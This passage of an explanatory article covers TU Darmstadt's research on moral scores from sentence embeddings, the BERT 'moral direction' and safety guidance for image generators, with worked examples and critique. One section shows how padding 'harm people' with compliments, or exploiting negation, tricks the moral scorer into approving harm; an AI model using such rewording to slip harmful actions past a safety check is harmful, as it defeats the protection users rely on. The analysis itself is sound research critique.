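# Moral directions in language models and safety guidance for image generators: the work of TU Darmstadt

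## The laboratory and the technical background

Language models and image generators learn from enormous collections of text and pictures from the internet, which include insults, pornography and violence. Since 2019, a group of researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt), in Germany, has argued that the same texts also record what people approve of and what they reject. In the group's view, a model that has learned objectionable material has therefore also learned the norms that condemn it, and engineers can use this knowledge to correct the model.

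The group first made the claim about text. According to TU Darmstadt's *The Moral Choice Machine*, the project page for the first system in the series, the numerical representations that computers derive from text contain knowledge of right and wrong as well as malicious biases. According to a 2022 press release, TU Darmstadt's *How to "detox" potentially offensive language from an AI*, others had already tried to clean up the output of language models, but here the assessment of good and bad came from the model itself, after its training on human text. The researchers still influence that assessment by choosing the phrases with which they probe the model, and they still have to show that the resulting scale tracks morality and not, say, politeness.

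A controlled experiment now supports the half of the claim about absorbing bad material. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator several times on collections that differed only in their size and their share of unsafe images. The lab's own classifier flagged 16.6% of the generated images as unsafe when the training data contained no unsafe images, and 26.4% when 9.6% of the training images were unsafe. Three outside classifiers gave different absolute rates but showed the same pattern. Nine in ten of the test prompts were adversarial; on the harmless ones, around 1% of the images were unsafe for every version of the generator. Discarding every training image that any of the four classifiers flagged lowered the rate only from 16.6% to 13.6%. The researchers suspect that the generator composes unsafe scenes from individually safe parts. Cleaning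 the data therefore helps, but leaves much of the unsafe output for other methods to correct.

The claim matters outside Darmstadt because it bears on two areas of AI safety, alignment and value learning. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their designers, users or society at large intend. It concerns what a system aims at and how it behaves, not how capable it is. Value learning is the effort to have an AI system learn what people value, so that it can act on those values. The system may learn from people's choices, their ratings of a system's answers or, as in the Darmstadt work, the texts they have written.

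### People, institutions and money

Kristian Kersting heads the university's Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Lab (AIML Lab), which produced the whole series. He works mainly on systems that combine learning with logic and probability. His homepage, *Prof. Dr. Kristian Kersting, FAAAI, FEurAI, FAAIA, FELLIS*, also lists him as founding co-director of hessian.AI, the AI centre of the state of Hesse, and head of a research department at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). Patrick Schramowski has done the most to advance the work on moral questions. He was a doctoral student at the lab from 2017 to 2023 and now leads a research group at DFKI. On his lab page, *Patrick Schramowski*, he describes his mission as studying how large models capture hidden knowledge and using it to address ethical concerns. His DFKI page, *Dr. rer. nat. Patrick Schramowski*, places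 him in Foundations of Systems AI, Kersting's department.

The early work on language drew on psychology as well as computer science. Sophie Jentzsch was first author of the 2019 paper that began the series, and Cigdem Turan joined for the papers that followed. Constantin Rothkopf, a co-author from the start, is professor of psychology of information processing at TU Darmstadt and, according to the science news service idw, founding director of its Centre for Cognitive Science.

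A younger group applied the idea to images, and most of its members have since moved into industry. Manuel Brack finished his doctoral work in 2025 and now works in San Jose on Firefly, Adobe's family of image generators. He writes in *Manuel Brack* that he also keeps an adjunct post at hessian.AI. Felix Friedrich was a doctoral student from 2021 to 2025. His homepage, *Felix Friedrich*, lists his employer as FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, in Montreal, but *No Safe Dose*, from May 2026, lists him at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators. Lukas Helff has been a doctoral student at the lab since 2023 and is also a research scientist at hessian.AI's service centre. He writes in hessian.AI's *Lukas Helff* that he builds models there to detect unsafe content.

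Most of the institutional money is public. hessian.AI links 13 universities. ProLOEWE's *Twelve million euros in funding for hessian.AI* puts the state's investment at 38 million euros by 2024, with 20 new professorships, before a further grant of twelve million. Kersting is also co-spokesperson of Reasonable Artificial Intelligence, a research cluster of six universities that the German Research Foundation is funding from 2026 to 2032. TU Darmstadt's *RAI* lists the cluster's aims as modular training, better reasoning and continuous learning. Moral norms are at most a side topic in the cluster.

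The research also has commercial ties. Aleph Alpha, an AI company in Heidelberg, runs a joint laboratory with the university, and Hütig (2024), in *Lab 1141 for safe and transparent GenAI*, reported that the company's research arm would pay for new doctoral positions there. (The number stands for the letters AA and DA, for Aleph Alpha and Darmstadt.) Kersting is an investor in Aleph Alpha. The company may soon combine with the Canadian firm Cohere, which announced a signed agreement on September 16, 2026. The deal needs regulators' approval, and Heidelberg would remain a research centre. Black Forest Labs supplied computing power for *No Safe Dose*, a study of how safe image generators are, and employed its first author at the time.

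Two further partners supply data and collaborators. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes large open datasets of images and captions, and Schramowski co-authored the 2022 paper on the largest, LAION-5B. The start-up Ontocord.AI appears beside the Darmstadt institutions on the project page of *LlavaGuard*, the lab's family of models for judging images. Felix Friedrich's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, lists him as a member of both LAION and Ontocord.AI.

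### Sentences as points in space

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The Universal Sentence Encoder, the Google model that the lab used at first, produces 512 numbers per sentence, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. An encoder might turn "help a neighbour" into (3, 4), "assist a neighbour" into (4, 3) and "rob a neighbour" into (4, −3). Each list can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

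The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, and all three arrows here have length 5. For "help" and "assist" the result is (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. For "help" and "rob" it is (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0, so the arrows are at right angles. Arrows that point in opposite directions give the minimum, −1.

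Real embeddings are less tidy than this. Encoders learn from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in similar contexts. For example, "help" and "harm" can both come before "your neighbour" in the same sentence. The embeddings of opposites may therefore lie quite close together. This makes a single similarity a poor measure of right and wrong, so the methods relevant here all use differences between similarities or between embeddings.

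Principal component analysis can find a meaningful difference by looking for the line along which a set of points varies most. Suppose four phrases have the embeddings (8, 6), (6, 8), (4, 2) and (2, 4). Subtracting their average, (5, 5), leaves (3, 1), (1, 3), (−1, −3) and (−3, −1). The squared distances of these points from the centre add up to 40. The horizontal axis accounts for 20, or half, and the diagonal that rises from left to right accounts for 32, or 80%. No other line accounts for more, so this diagonal is the first principal component. Each phrase's position along the diagonal now describes it fairly well with a single number, about +2.8 for the first two phrases and −2.8 for the others.

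The calculation finds the largest variation among the phrases, whatever its cause. If the first two phrases were "help people" and "thank people" and the others "rob people" and "hurt people", the diagonal might be a moral scale, but if the phrases differed more in topic than in decency, it would be a scale of topics. Which end counts as positive is also arbitrary. Whether the line measures morality depends on the choice of phrases and has to be checked against human judgements that were not used to find the line.

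### The gender direction and the word association test

Both of the lab's methods for scoring actions come from research on prejudice in word embeddings, which represent single words. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) worked with embeddings from Google News articles. They took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and ran a principal component analysis on the differences between the embeddings in each pair. One component accounted for most of the variation, and they called it the gender direction.

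A direction like this can be used to score words, or to remove the part of their embeddings that lies along it. A word's score is its position along the direction. "Nurse" and "homemaker" scored towards "she", and "captain" and "philosopher" towards "he", although none of these words has a gender by definition. Removal sets the score to zero. If the gender direction is (1, 0) and the embedding of "nurse" is (0.6, 0.8), its gender score is 0.6, and removal leaves (0, 0.8), which the method then rescales to length 1. Removal worked less well than scoring. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that stereotypically male words still clustered with each other afterwards, as did stereotypically female words, so a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart. A single direction can therefore measure a concept well without capturing all of it. The lab's moral direction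 of 2021 follows Bolukbasi's method, with approved and condemned actions in place of the gendered pairs.

The lab's earlier score, from 2019, owes more to Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan (2017), who introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on a psychological test that times how quickly people sort words into pairs of categories. For each word w, WEAT computes

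s(w) = average cosine of w with pleasant words − average cosine of w with unpleasant words

If "rose" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the pleasant words and 0.2 to the unpleasant ones, its score is 0.3. If the averages for "wasp" are 0.2 and 0.6, its score is −0.4. The test subtracts the mean score of a set of insects from that of a set of flowers and divides the difference by the standard deviation of all the scores to get an effect size. To check whether chance could explain the difference, it reshuffles the words between the two sets many times and counts how often a difference at least as large occurs.

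Flowers scored as more pleasant than insects, with an effect size of 1.50, and typical European American first names scored as more pleasant than African American ones, with an effect size of 1.41. In a related calculation, the association of occupations with women closely followed the real share of women in those jobs. The same geometry therefore reflected a harmless preference, a racial prejudice and a fact about the labour market, and a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which is which.

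The Darmstadt group proposed to add moral norms to that list. Jentzsch's 2019 paper borrowed Caliskan's title, replacing "biases" with "moral choices". The group moved from words to sentences because moral judgments depend on more than the verb. In TU Darmstadt's example, killing living beings is objectionable but killing time is fine. As in the earlier work, an embedding can show that people's texts link an action with disapproval, but concluding that the action is wrong, or that a model will avoid it, would need a further argument.

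### How a diffusion model makes an image

The lab's work on image generators involves diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Luca Eyring, who works on such models, explains in TUM's *Interview with the Recipent of the Google PhD Fellowship 2025* that engineers gradually corrupt real images with noise and train the model to reverse the process. The model can then turn pure noise into a new image.

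The network learns to predict the noise that training adds to an image. For example, if a pixel's true value is 1 and the random noise is −0.5, training might mix them as 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.5. The network receives the 0.5 and the strength of the noise, and has to predict the −0.5. This prediction is called the noise estimate. If it is correct, the original value can be calculated from it: (0.5 − 0.6 × (−0.5)) / 0.8 = 1. Training repeats this over millions of images and at every strength of noise, adjusting the network to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

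When the model generates an image, there is no original to recover. At the start nearly everything is noise and many pictures are still possible, so the best estimate is roughly a blurry average of them. The program therefore removes only some of the estimated noise, runs the network on the result and repeats this, often for about fifty steps. The broad layout settles before the details. Stable Diffusion, the openly available 2022 model that much of the lab's image work builds on, does all this on a compressed version of the picture, which has 16,384 numbers instead of the 786,432 in a 512 by 512 pixel colour image. A decoder then expands the result to full size.

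The user's prompt enters as an embedding, which the network takes into account at each step. On its own this influence tends to be too weak, and the standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans (2022) described in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the engineers leave out the caption for a random share of the images, so that one network learns to estimate noise both with and without a prompt. During generation the program computes both estimates and combines them:

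guided estimate = estimate without prompt + scale × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Suppose the estimate for one number in the picture is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At a scale of 0, the prompt has no effect and the result is 0.20. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary estimate with the prompt, 0.30. At 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95, far above both of the network's estimates. Pictures made this way match their prompts better, but they are less varied and, at very high scales, have garish colours.

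The bracket in the formula is a subtraction of the same kind as "she" minus "he". The result is a direction that represents what the prompt contributes, and the program can amplify it. A developer can also compute a second difference from a text other than the user's prompt, such as a description of violence, and push the estimate away from it. This is the idea behind the lab's Safe Latent Diffusion. Brack's doctoral thesis, *Instructing Generative Image Models*, treats this method and Fair Diffusion, a related method for social bias, as part of a larger set of tools for controlling what a generator depicts. These tools need little or no extra training because the model already contains the concepts they use to steer it.

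## 2019–2020: scoring actions with sentence embeddings

The Moral Choice Machine was the lab's first system for extracting norms from a text model. The researchers presented it at a conference on AI and ethics in early 2019 and published a longer paper in May 2020. A user enters a short description of an action, such as "smile" or "kill people", and the system returns a number called the moral score. A higher score is meant to indicate that people find the action more acceptable.

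TU Darmstadt's *Developing a moral compass from human texts* (2019) presents the method as both a compass for autonomous machines and a way to study the values in a collection of texts. Both uses require measuring those values correctly, but a compass must also rank the very different actions a machine might choose between, and the method turned out to be weakest at this.

### From a question to a score

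Cigdem Turan, a co-author of the longer paper, explained in an interview for Fitzgeorge-Balfour's *The moral machine* (2020) that the score is based on the idea that the question "Should I kill?" ought to lie closer to "No, you shouldn't" than to "Yes, you should".

The program puts the action into ten question templates: "Is it okay to …?", "Should I …?", "Shall I …?", "May I …?", "Is it allowed to …?", "Is it recommended to …?", "Is it desired to …?", "Is it polite to …?", "Is it good behaviour to …?" and "Is it exemplary to …?" Each question has a "yes" and a "no" answer in matching grammar, such as "Yes, it is" and "No, it is not". The Universal Sentence Encoder produces an embedding for the question and for both answers, and the program computes

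template score = cos(question, "yes" answer) − cos(question, "no" answer)

The moral score of an action is its average score over the ten templates. For example, if "Should I murder?" has a similarity of 0.50 to "Yes, you should" and 0.56 to "No, you should not", the score for that template is 0.50 − 0.56 = −0.06. If the similarities for "Is it polite to murder?" are 0.47 and 0.51, that template scores −0.04, and the average of the two is −0.05. The real average for "murder" over all ten templates was also about −0.05.

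The researchers used several templates because the wording of a question can change its answer, but the ten questions also differ in substance. Some concern permission, and others advice or manners. Brushing one's teeth, for example, is surely allowed and recommended, but not exemplary. The group described its approach as deontological, meaning concerned with whether an action is required, forbidden or permitted in itself, regardless of its consequences. But averaging the answers into a single score hides the difference between required and merely permitted actions, and the question about politeness adds etiquette to the score.

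The method also assumes that a fitting answer lies close to its question. This has some basis, because Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, trained the encoder partly to link remarks in conversations to their replies. But similarity also depends on topic. In one of the lab's illustrations, bread scored 0.62 as an answer to "What to put in the toaster?", old pizza 0.49, a sock 0.42 and "my hamster" 0.39. Bread would come first simply because people so often write about bread and toasters together, but the university presented the ranking as knowledge that one should toast bread and not a hamster.

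The moral score avoids the worst of this problem because neither "Yes, you should" nor "No, you should not" is about a particular topic. When every embedding has length 1, the formula simplifies to question · ("yes" − "no"). The score is therefore, up to a fixed factor, the question's position along a line from the "no" answer to the "yes" answer. The arithmetic does not guarantee that this line measures morality or that zero separates right from wrong.

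The researchers first checked the same subtraction on gender bias, which others had already found in embeddings. They asked questions such as "Was the plumber here today?" and compared "Yes, he was" with "Yes, she was". Nurses and receptionists came out on the female side, and plumbers and presidents on the male side, so the technique can pick up a known association from whole sentences.

### The test on a hundred verbs

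For the main experiment, the researchers needed actions that people clearly approve of or reject. They took about 20,000 verbs from word embeddings trained on Google News and scored each with WEAT, using long lists of pleasant and unpleasant words. The 50 highest-scoring verbs became the "dos" and the 50 lowest the "don'ts". Then they ran all 100 through the Moral Choice Machine.

In TU Darmstadt's 2019 paper, the dos have a mean score of −0.007 and the don'ts a mean of −0.369, with standard deviations of 0.18 and 0.17, so a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The moral scores correlated with the WEAT scores at 0.73. The two measures come from different models trained on different texts, so the agreement suggests that the valuation is a fairly general feature of written English.

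The average do was slightly closer to "no" than to "yes", so a score's sign alone doesn't classify an action. The best dividing line was at about −0.2, near the overall mean of −0.188. The 2020 paper puts the line at −0.02 but repeats the mean of −0.188, almost certainly because the scale changed and the text kept the old means by mistake. The 2019 abstract defines the score as the sum over the ten templates, whereas the 2020 paper uses the average, and its table lists "smile" at 0.034 instead of 0.348. *BERT has a Moral Compass* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2019) gives averaged results for the same test, with an overall mean of −0.018. The line is therefore at −0.2 for sums and −0.02 for averages. All the scores below are averages.

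The choice of verbs is a more serious problem. The pleasant list includes "rainbow", "diploma" and "vacation", and the unpleasant list includes "cancer", "poverty" and "vomit". Verbs that resemble these words are pleasant or unpleasant, but not necessarily right or wrong. Eleven of the 50 dos, including "hug", "love" and "gift", were on the pleasant list, and six of the don'ts were on the unpleasant one. "Brunch" and "picnic" were among the ten best dos. "Murder" was only the tenth worst of the don'ts, and "rot" scored lower. The don'ts included "miscount" and "suppurate" but not "steal" or "lie".

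The test therefore can't show whether the machine measures morality or pleasantness. The researchers also looked up their verbs in AFINN, a dictionary that rates words from −5 to +5 for negative or positive feeling. The dos averaged 1.12 and the don'ts −0.90, but these ratings measure sentiment too, so they can't settle the question. The encoder certainly contains a scale of pleasantness. Cer and colleagues ran WEAT on it and found that it associates flowers with pleasant words more strongly than insects, with an effect size of 1.38, nearly as large as in ordinary word embeddings. The correlation of 0.73 is probably higher than it would be for verbs in general, because the researchers kept only the two extremes of their list. To separate the two explanations, they would have needed to test actions that are pleasant but wrong, such as enjoying stolen wine, and unpleasant duties, such as telling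 a friend bad news.

At about the same time, researchers in Toronto treated this distinction more carefully. In *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020) classified words in stages, deciding first whether a word is morally relevant and only then whether it is morally good or bad. They gave "dessert" as an example of a word that is pleasant but not morally relevant. When they tested the method on their own word lists, leaving out one word at a time, it got the first decision right in 84% of cases and the second in 90%. Across more than 12,000 words, its moral scores correlated only 0.43 with people's ratings of pleasantness. The solution is incomplete, because they used emotionally neutral words as their examples of moral irrelevance, so the first stage may partly detect strong feeling.

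### Actions in context

The 2020 paper moved on to phrases, where a sentence encoder should have an advantage over word embeddings. The group scored verbs combined with different objects and circumstances. "Kill time" scored highest among the phrases with "kill", followed by "kill a killer", "kill mosquitos", "kill" on its own and "kill people". Having a gun to hunt animals scored higher than having a gun to kill people, and helping old people scored higher than helping a thief. These orderings are sensible, and a list of pleasant and unpleasant verbs could not have produced them, because each comparison keeps the same verb.

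The results are less convincing when compared with neighbouring entries. The researchers reported that it is essential to eat but that one should not eat dirt, and "eat dirt" did score lower than "eat". But "eat bread" scored even lower than "eat dirt". Comparisons between different verbs were worse, as the following scores from TU Darmstadt's 2020 paper show.

| Action | Moral score |
|---|---|
| Greet my friend | 0.036 |
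| Kill time | 0.009 |
| Torture prisoners | 0.003 |
| Go to school | 0.002 |
| Have a gun to kill people | −0.039 |
| Eat bread | −0.041 |
| Kill people | −0.047 |
| Marry a man | −0.047 |
| Pursue the truth | −0.049 |
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Trust a machine | −0.058 |
| Eat animal products | −0.061 |

The machine classed torturing prisoners as a "do" and scored it just above going to school. Eating animal products got the lowest score, below killing people. The researchers drew attention to both results themselves. They concluded that the machine can rank variations on one action, but that its ranking of different actions is questionable. Even the first part of this conclusion overstates the machine's ability, since "torture prisoners" also scored higher than "torture", "torture my friend" and "torture people". The group could not trace the cause because Google had not published the encoder's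 training data.

This is a serious limitation for a moral compass. A robot or chatbot would need comparisons between different kinds of action, which the researchers considered unreliable, far more often than comparisons such as killing time versus killing people.

### Retraining on five centuries of text

The other proposed use was as a microscope for examining the values in texts. If an encoder's scores reflect its training texts, then encoders trained on different texts should reveal different values. To test this, the group trained the existing encoder further on one collection at a time, partly by having it predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. The collections were Reuters news from 1987, 1996–97 and 2008–09, digitised British Library books from 1510 to 1899, and a mixture of religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries. The nineteenth-century books contained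 231 million sentences, while the 1987 news contained only 107,000 and the religious and constitutional texts 168,000.

The researchers scored and ranked around 125 actions for each collection. "Become a good parent" ranked third in the news from 1987, first in 1996–97 and ninth in 2008–09, while going to work and to school rose to second and third. Turan told Fitzgeorge-Balfour that marriage and parenthood were still positive in the latest news, though less so than before. Going to church ranked 11th in the religious and constitutional texts but 94th in the news from 1987.

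Other changes are hard to interpret as changes in values. "Kill time" ranked 51st in 1987, 76th in 1996–97 and first in 2008–09. In the oldest books, torturing oneself and torturing a friend were among the three best actions. The researchers wrote that every collection reflected a strongly negative view of killing people. But in the religious and constitutional texts, "kill people" ranked 67th, in the middle of the list and well above "be moral", at 121st. Every action scored above zero in those texts, including "kill people". The meaning of zero evidently changes with each retraining, so only the ranks are comparable across collections.

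Another difficulty is that many of the actions never occur in the texts. The researchers checked whether each verb and its context appeared together within two consecutive sentences, and marked the pairs that never did. Four of the five highest-scoring actions for the 1987 news were marked, including "smile to my friend" and "help coworkers". "Travel to Germany" ranked second for the religious and constitutional texts, which never mention it. "Divorce my wife" had the third-lowest score for the 1987 news, although the word "divorce" never occurred there.

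An encoder can generalise to phrases it has not seen. If many sentences praise kindness to colleagues, a high score for helping coworkers would be a fair inference even if that phrase never appears. But the encoder had also learned from modern web pages before the retraining, and it presumably kept some of those associations. When a text never mentions an action, the score may come from related sentences, from the earlier training or from an accident of the retraining. The researchers found that scores changed whether or not the text mentioned the action, and they left the mechanism to future work.

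The same uncertainty affects the more plausible results. Over the nineteenth century, the scores for marrying different kinds of people went up and down, but their order stayed the same in every decade. That order could reflect a stable norm or be left over from the encoder's original training. Work and school might have risen in the news because Reuters changed what it reported on, without any change in what people approved of. Retraining the encoder several times on the same collection would at least show how far ranks move by chance.

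*Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017), an earlier study, warns against dwelling on the rank of individual words in such comparisons, because embeddings are noisy, and concentrates on large shifts. Xie and colleagues could compare their results with known history. Using embeddings that other researchers had aligned from decade to decade, they found that "slavery" moved towards vice, with a drop around the American Civil War, while "democracy" became more positive. They also compared their scores for eight topics, such as abortion, with a 2013 survey in 40 countries and found a visible correspondence. The Darmstadt rankings have no comparable link to outside evidence, so although they show that the choice of training texts affects the moral score, they are not a reliable record of what people in 1600 or 1987 thought about a particular action.

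### Harming nice people

The researchers also found a simple way to fool the machine. "Harm people" had a score of −0.058, one of the lowest in their experiments. When they described the victims more and more kindly, the score rose:

- "harm good people": −0.035
- "harm good and nice people": −0.026
- "harm good, nice and friendly people": −0.021
- "harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people": +0.019

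Most people would say the victims' kindness makes the harm no better, and perhaps worse. The scores probably result from the way the encoder combines words. The version the group used for its basic experiments averages the embeddings of the words and word pairs in a sentence, then passes the result through a neural network. "Harm" is one of four words in "Should I harm people?", but one of twelve in the longest version, where seven of the others are compliments. The network could correct for this after the averaging, but the scores suggest that it does so poorly. The result also supports the suspicion that the score partly measures pleasantness, since the adjectives change the tone of the question but not the action.

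Other researchers had found that language models often treat a statement and its negation as equally likely, and the group confirmed that its machine had the same weakness. This is a problem for a system that works by comparing "you should" with "you should not", and someone could exploit it to get a bad action approved by rewording the request.

The group proposed to train the encoder further on actions that people had rated for their morality. This could reduce the errors, but the norms would then come partly from the raters, which would make it harder to test the claim that ordinary text already supplies them. TU Darmstadt's 2020 paper also mentions more ambitious plans, such as using the scores to constrain systems that learn by trial and error, or letting people correct a robot's moral scores in conversation. The lab next replaced the encoder with one based on BERT, a newer language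 model from Google, which raised the correlation on the same kind of verb test from 0.73 to 0.88. It also began to look for a moral direction in the embeddings.

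## 2021–2022: a moral direction in BERT

The Moral Choice Machine compared each question with a "yes" and a "no" answer. Its successor, MoralDirection, instead scores an action by its position along a single line in a language model's embedding space, which runs from actions that people condemn to actions that they welcome. The group sketched the idea in 2019 and developed it in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2021), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2022. The paper argues that BERT contains such a line, that positions along it agree with people's moral opinions, and that a program can use it to keep another language model from writing offensive text.

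### Finding the line

Google trained BERT on about 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia, hiding some of the words and having the network predict them. BERT represents each word of a sentence separately, so the lab used Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a version with further training that produces one embedding for the whole sentence. The method then takes four steps:

1. Choose a set of verbs, some clearly good, some clearly bad and some in between.
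2. Insert each verb into the ten question templates of the Moral Choice Machine and average the ten embeddings.
3. Run a principal component analysis on these averages. The first component, the line along which the verbs vary most, is the moral direction, m.
4. Find the position of a new phrase along this line, and divide it by the size of the score for "kill people", the most extreme in the set.

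If u is the embedding of the phrase and k the embedding of "kill people", the formula is

moral score = (u · m) / |k · m|

In two dimensions, m might be (0.8, 0.6) and "kill people" might lie at (−4, −3). Its raw score is then 0.8 × (−4) + 0.6 × (−3) = −5, and dividing by 5 gives a moral score of −1. If "greet my friend" lies at (3.5, 2), its raw score is 2.8 + 1.2 = 4 and its moral score is 0.8, the same as the real score for greeting a friend.

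The paper gives the number of verbs as 54, but its supplement lists 64, and the researchers drew 64 verbs whenever they wanted another set of the same size. The list starts with 24 friendly or pleasant verbs, such as "smile", "hug" and "volunteer", followed by 24 harmful ones, such as "murder", "slander" and "pollute", and 16 others. Most of the last 16 are neutral, like "eat" and "travel", but they include "steal" and "lie".

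Bolukbasi's gender direction came from the differences between paired words. Actions have no such natural pairs, so the Darmstadt group analysed the verbs themselves. The method uses no labels for which verbs are good, and either end of the direction can come out positive. In the 2019 version, "welcome" had a raw score of −7.9, and Schramowski and colleagues explained that negative scores meant approval.

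The moral direction was found in SBERT, and the further training that turns BERT into SBERT proved essential to it. *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues, 2022) deals mainly with other languages, but it also repeats the English test with ordinary BERT, averaging its word embeddings. The resulting scores correlated at −0.13 with people's answers, against 0.79 for SBERT. Ordinary BERT may still contain information about right and wrong, but its largest direction of variation doesn't follow it. SBERT's extra training used pairs of sentences that people had labelled by whether one follows from or contradicts the other. The labels aren't about morals, but training on them pushes contradictory sentences apart, which may also separate approval from disapproval.

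### Comparing the scores with people's answers

The researchers compared the scores with the answers of two groups of people. The first was 29 students in Darmstadt, who answered 117 questions with "yes" or "no". Of these, 23 contained only a verb ("Should I kill?"), 82 added some context ("Should I kill time?") and 12 used "be", "become" or "have", which mean little on their own.

The second group answered the same questions through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers wanted participants from every continent, but the platform had few workers in some countries. Of the 234 people whose answers they kept, 180 lived in Brazil, India, the United Kingdom or the United States. Only five lived in Africa, four of them in Nigeria and one in Ethiopia.

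The human score for an action is twice the share of "yes" answers, minus 1. If 90% of people answer "yes", the score is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. BERT's moral scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' scores and at 0.79 with the online participants' scores, so they account for roughly 60% of the variation in people's answers. The following selection shows where BERT's scores and the human scores agree and differ.

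| Action | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Having savings | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Stealing money | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Eating humans | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.7 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
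| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |

The ordering is much better than that of the Moral Choice Machine, which scored killing people above eating animal products. Killing time and killing people are now far apart, and helping a thief scores below helping old people. The worst error is for eating meat, which scores 0.1 above eating humans, whereas the online participants put the two 1.5 points apart. BERT also scores helping old people below killing time, an order that probably no one in either group of participants intended.

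Some of these errors probably come from the wording. Hämmerl and colleagues found that such models rely heavily on individual words and, like the Moral Choice Machine, often handle negation incorrectly.

People also disagreed with each other. The students mostly rejected having a gun for self-defence, while the online participants were evenly split. BERT's score matched the students' view, and the researchers presented this as agreement with their regional study, but a single score cannot represent the views of groups that differ.

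The online answers are noisy, even after the researchers removed 48 participants who failed control questions or gave mostly the same answer. The score of −0.8 for killing people means that about one in ten participants answered "yes", and the −0.6 for harming people means that one in five did. People who answer at random pull all the scores towards zero by the same proportion, which hardly affects the correlation. But small differences between the online scores, or between them and the students' scores, carry little information.

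The test was also easier than one would expect from the number of questions, because nearly every verb in these new phrases had helped to define the moral direction. It is still a real test, since the researchers never used people's answers to find the direction, but it can't show how well the method works for actions unlike those on the list.

The group also used the students' answers to test whether context changes people's moral judgements. For each phrase, they took the difference between its score and the score of the bare verb, dropped any minus sign and tested whether the differences were greater than zero. The result was highly significant, but it could hardly have been otherwise, because without minus signs every difference is zero or positive, even if it comes from a single careless answer. The reported test statistic, 2,278, is exactly the maximum for 67 nonzero differences. Context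 surely does change people's judgements, as the scores for killing time and killing people show, but this test adds no evidence for that.

A further experiment used longer statements from ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. The dataset contains pairs of statements in which a small change makes an acceptable action unacceptable. In one pair, someone shoots at a paper target in one version and at a person in the other. In another pair, the narrator hides either for a game of hide-and-seek or because a partner has found out about an affair. The researchers tested 966 pairs from the test set, and the acceptable version had the higher moral score in 813 of them (84.16%). Guessing would get about half right. The method used none of the dataset's training examples.

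This is the best evidence that the direction works on more than short phrases. But the unacceptable version often contains a more unpleasant word or event, and the researchers didn't report how well an ordinary sentiment score would do on the same pairs. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the 813 correct answers required moral information rather than just sentiment.

The group could not apply the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, because OpenAI gave outsiders no access to the model's embeddings. Instead, they asked it the study's questions after showing it the answers for "kill" and "love". GPT-3 agreed with the majority of people in 86.48% of cases, compared with 53.98% for random answers. The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-3 also had a moral direction, but a model can answer such questions correctly without representing moral knowledge along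 a single direction.

### How much the choice of verbs explains

The paper states that the first component explains "the majority of variance", but it explains 25.64% of the variation among the verbs. That is still a large share for a single component. Once their average is subtracted, 64 points can vary in at most 63 independent directions, so each direction would account for about 1.6% if the variation were spread evenly.

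The second and third components correlated with the students' answers at only 0.03 and −0.01, and the researchers concluded that the first component is *the* moral direction. These correlations show that the other two components don't track people's answers, but they can't show that morality has only one dimension in BERT. Each human score is a single number on a scale from "no" to "yes", so a comparison with these scores would not reveal it if BERT represented cruelty and dishonesty along two separate directions.

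Later research on newer language models suggests that they have several moral directions. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into categories such as care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these categories correspond to clearly separable directions inside the models. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found six directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.26, so they shared a component but were far from identical. A single moral direction may therefore be a reasonable summary of several related ones.

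A more basic difficulty is that the choice of verbs can determine the first principal component, even when the embedding space stays the same. Suppose that good verbs lie 3 units from the centre on one side of a moral line, bad verbs lie 3 units away on the other side, and neutral verbs lie at the centre. If 48 of 64 verbs are good or bad, the variance along this line is 48 × 9 / 64 = 6.75. If only 8 are, it is 8 × 9 / 64 = 1.125. Now suppose that the verbs also vary along an unrelated line, such as from physical to mental actions, with a variance of 2. The first component will then be the moral line for the first set of verbs and the unrelated line for the second.

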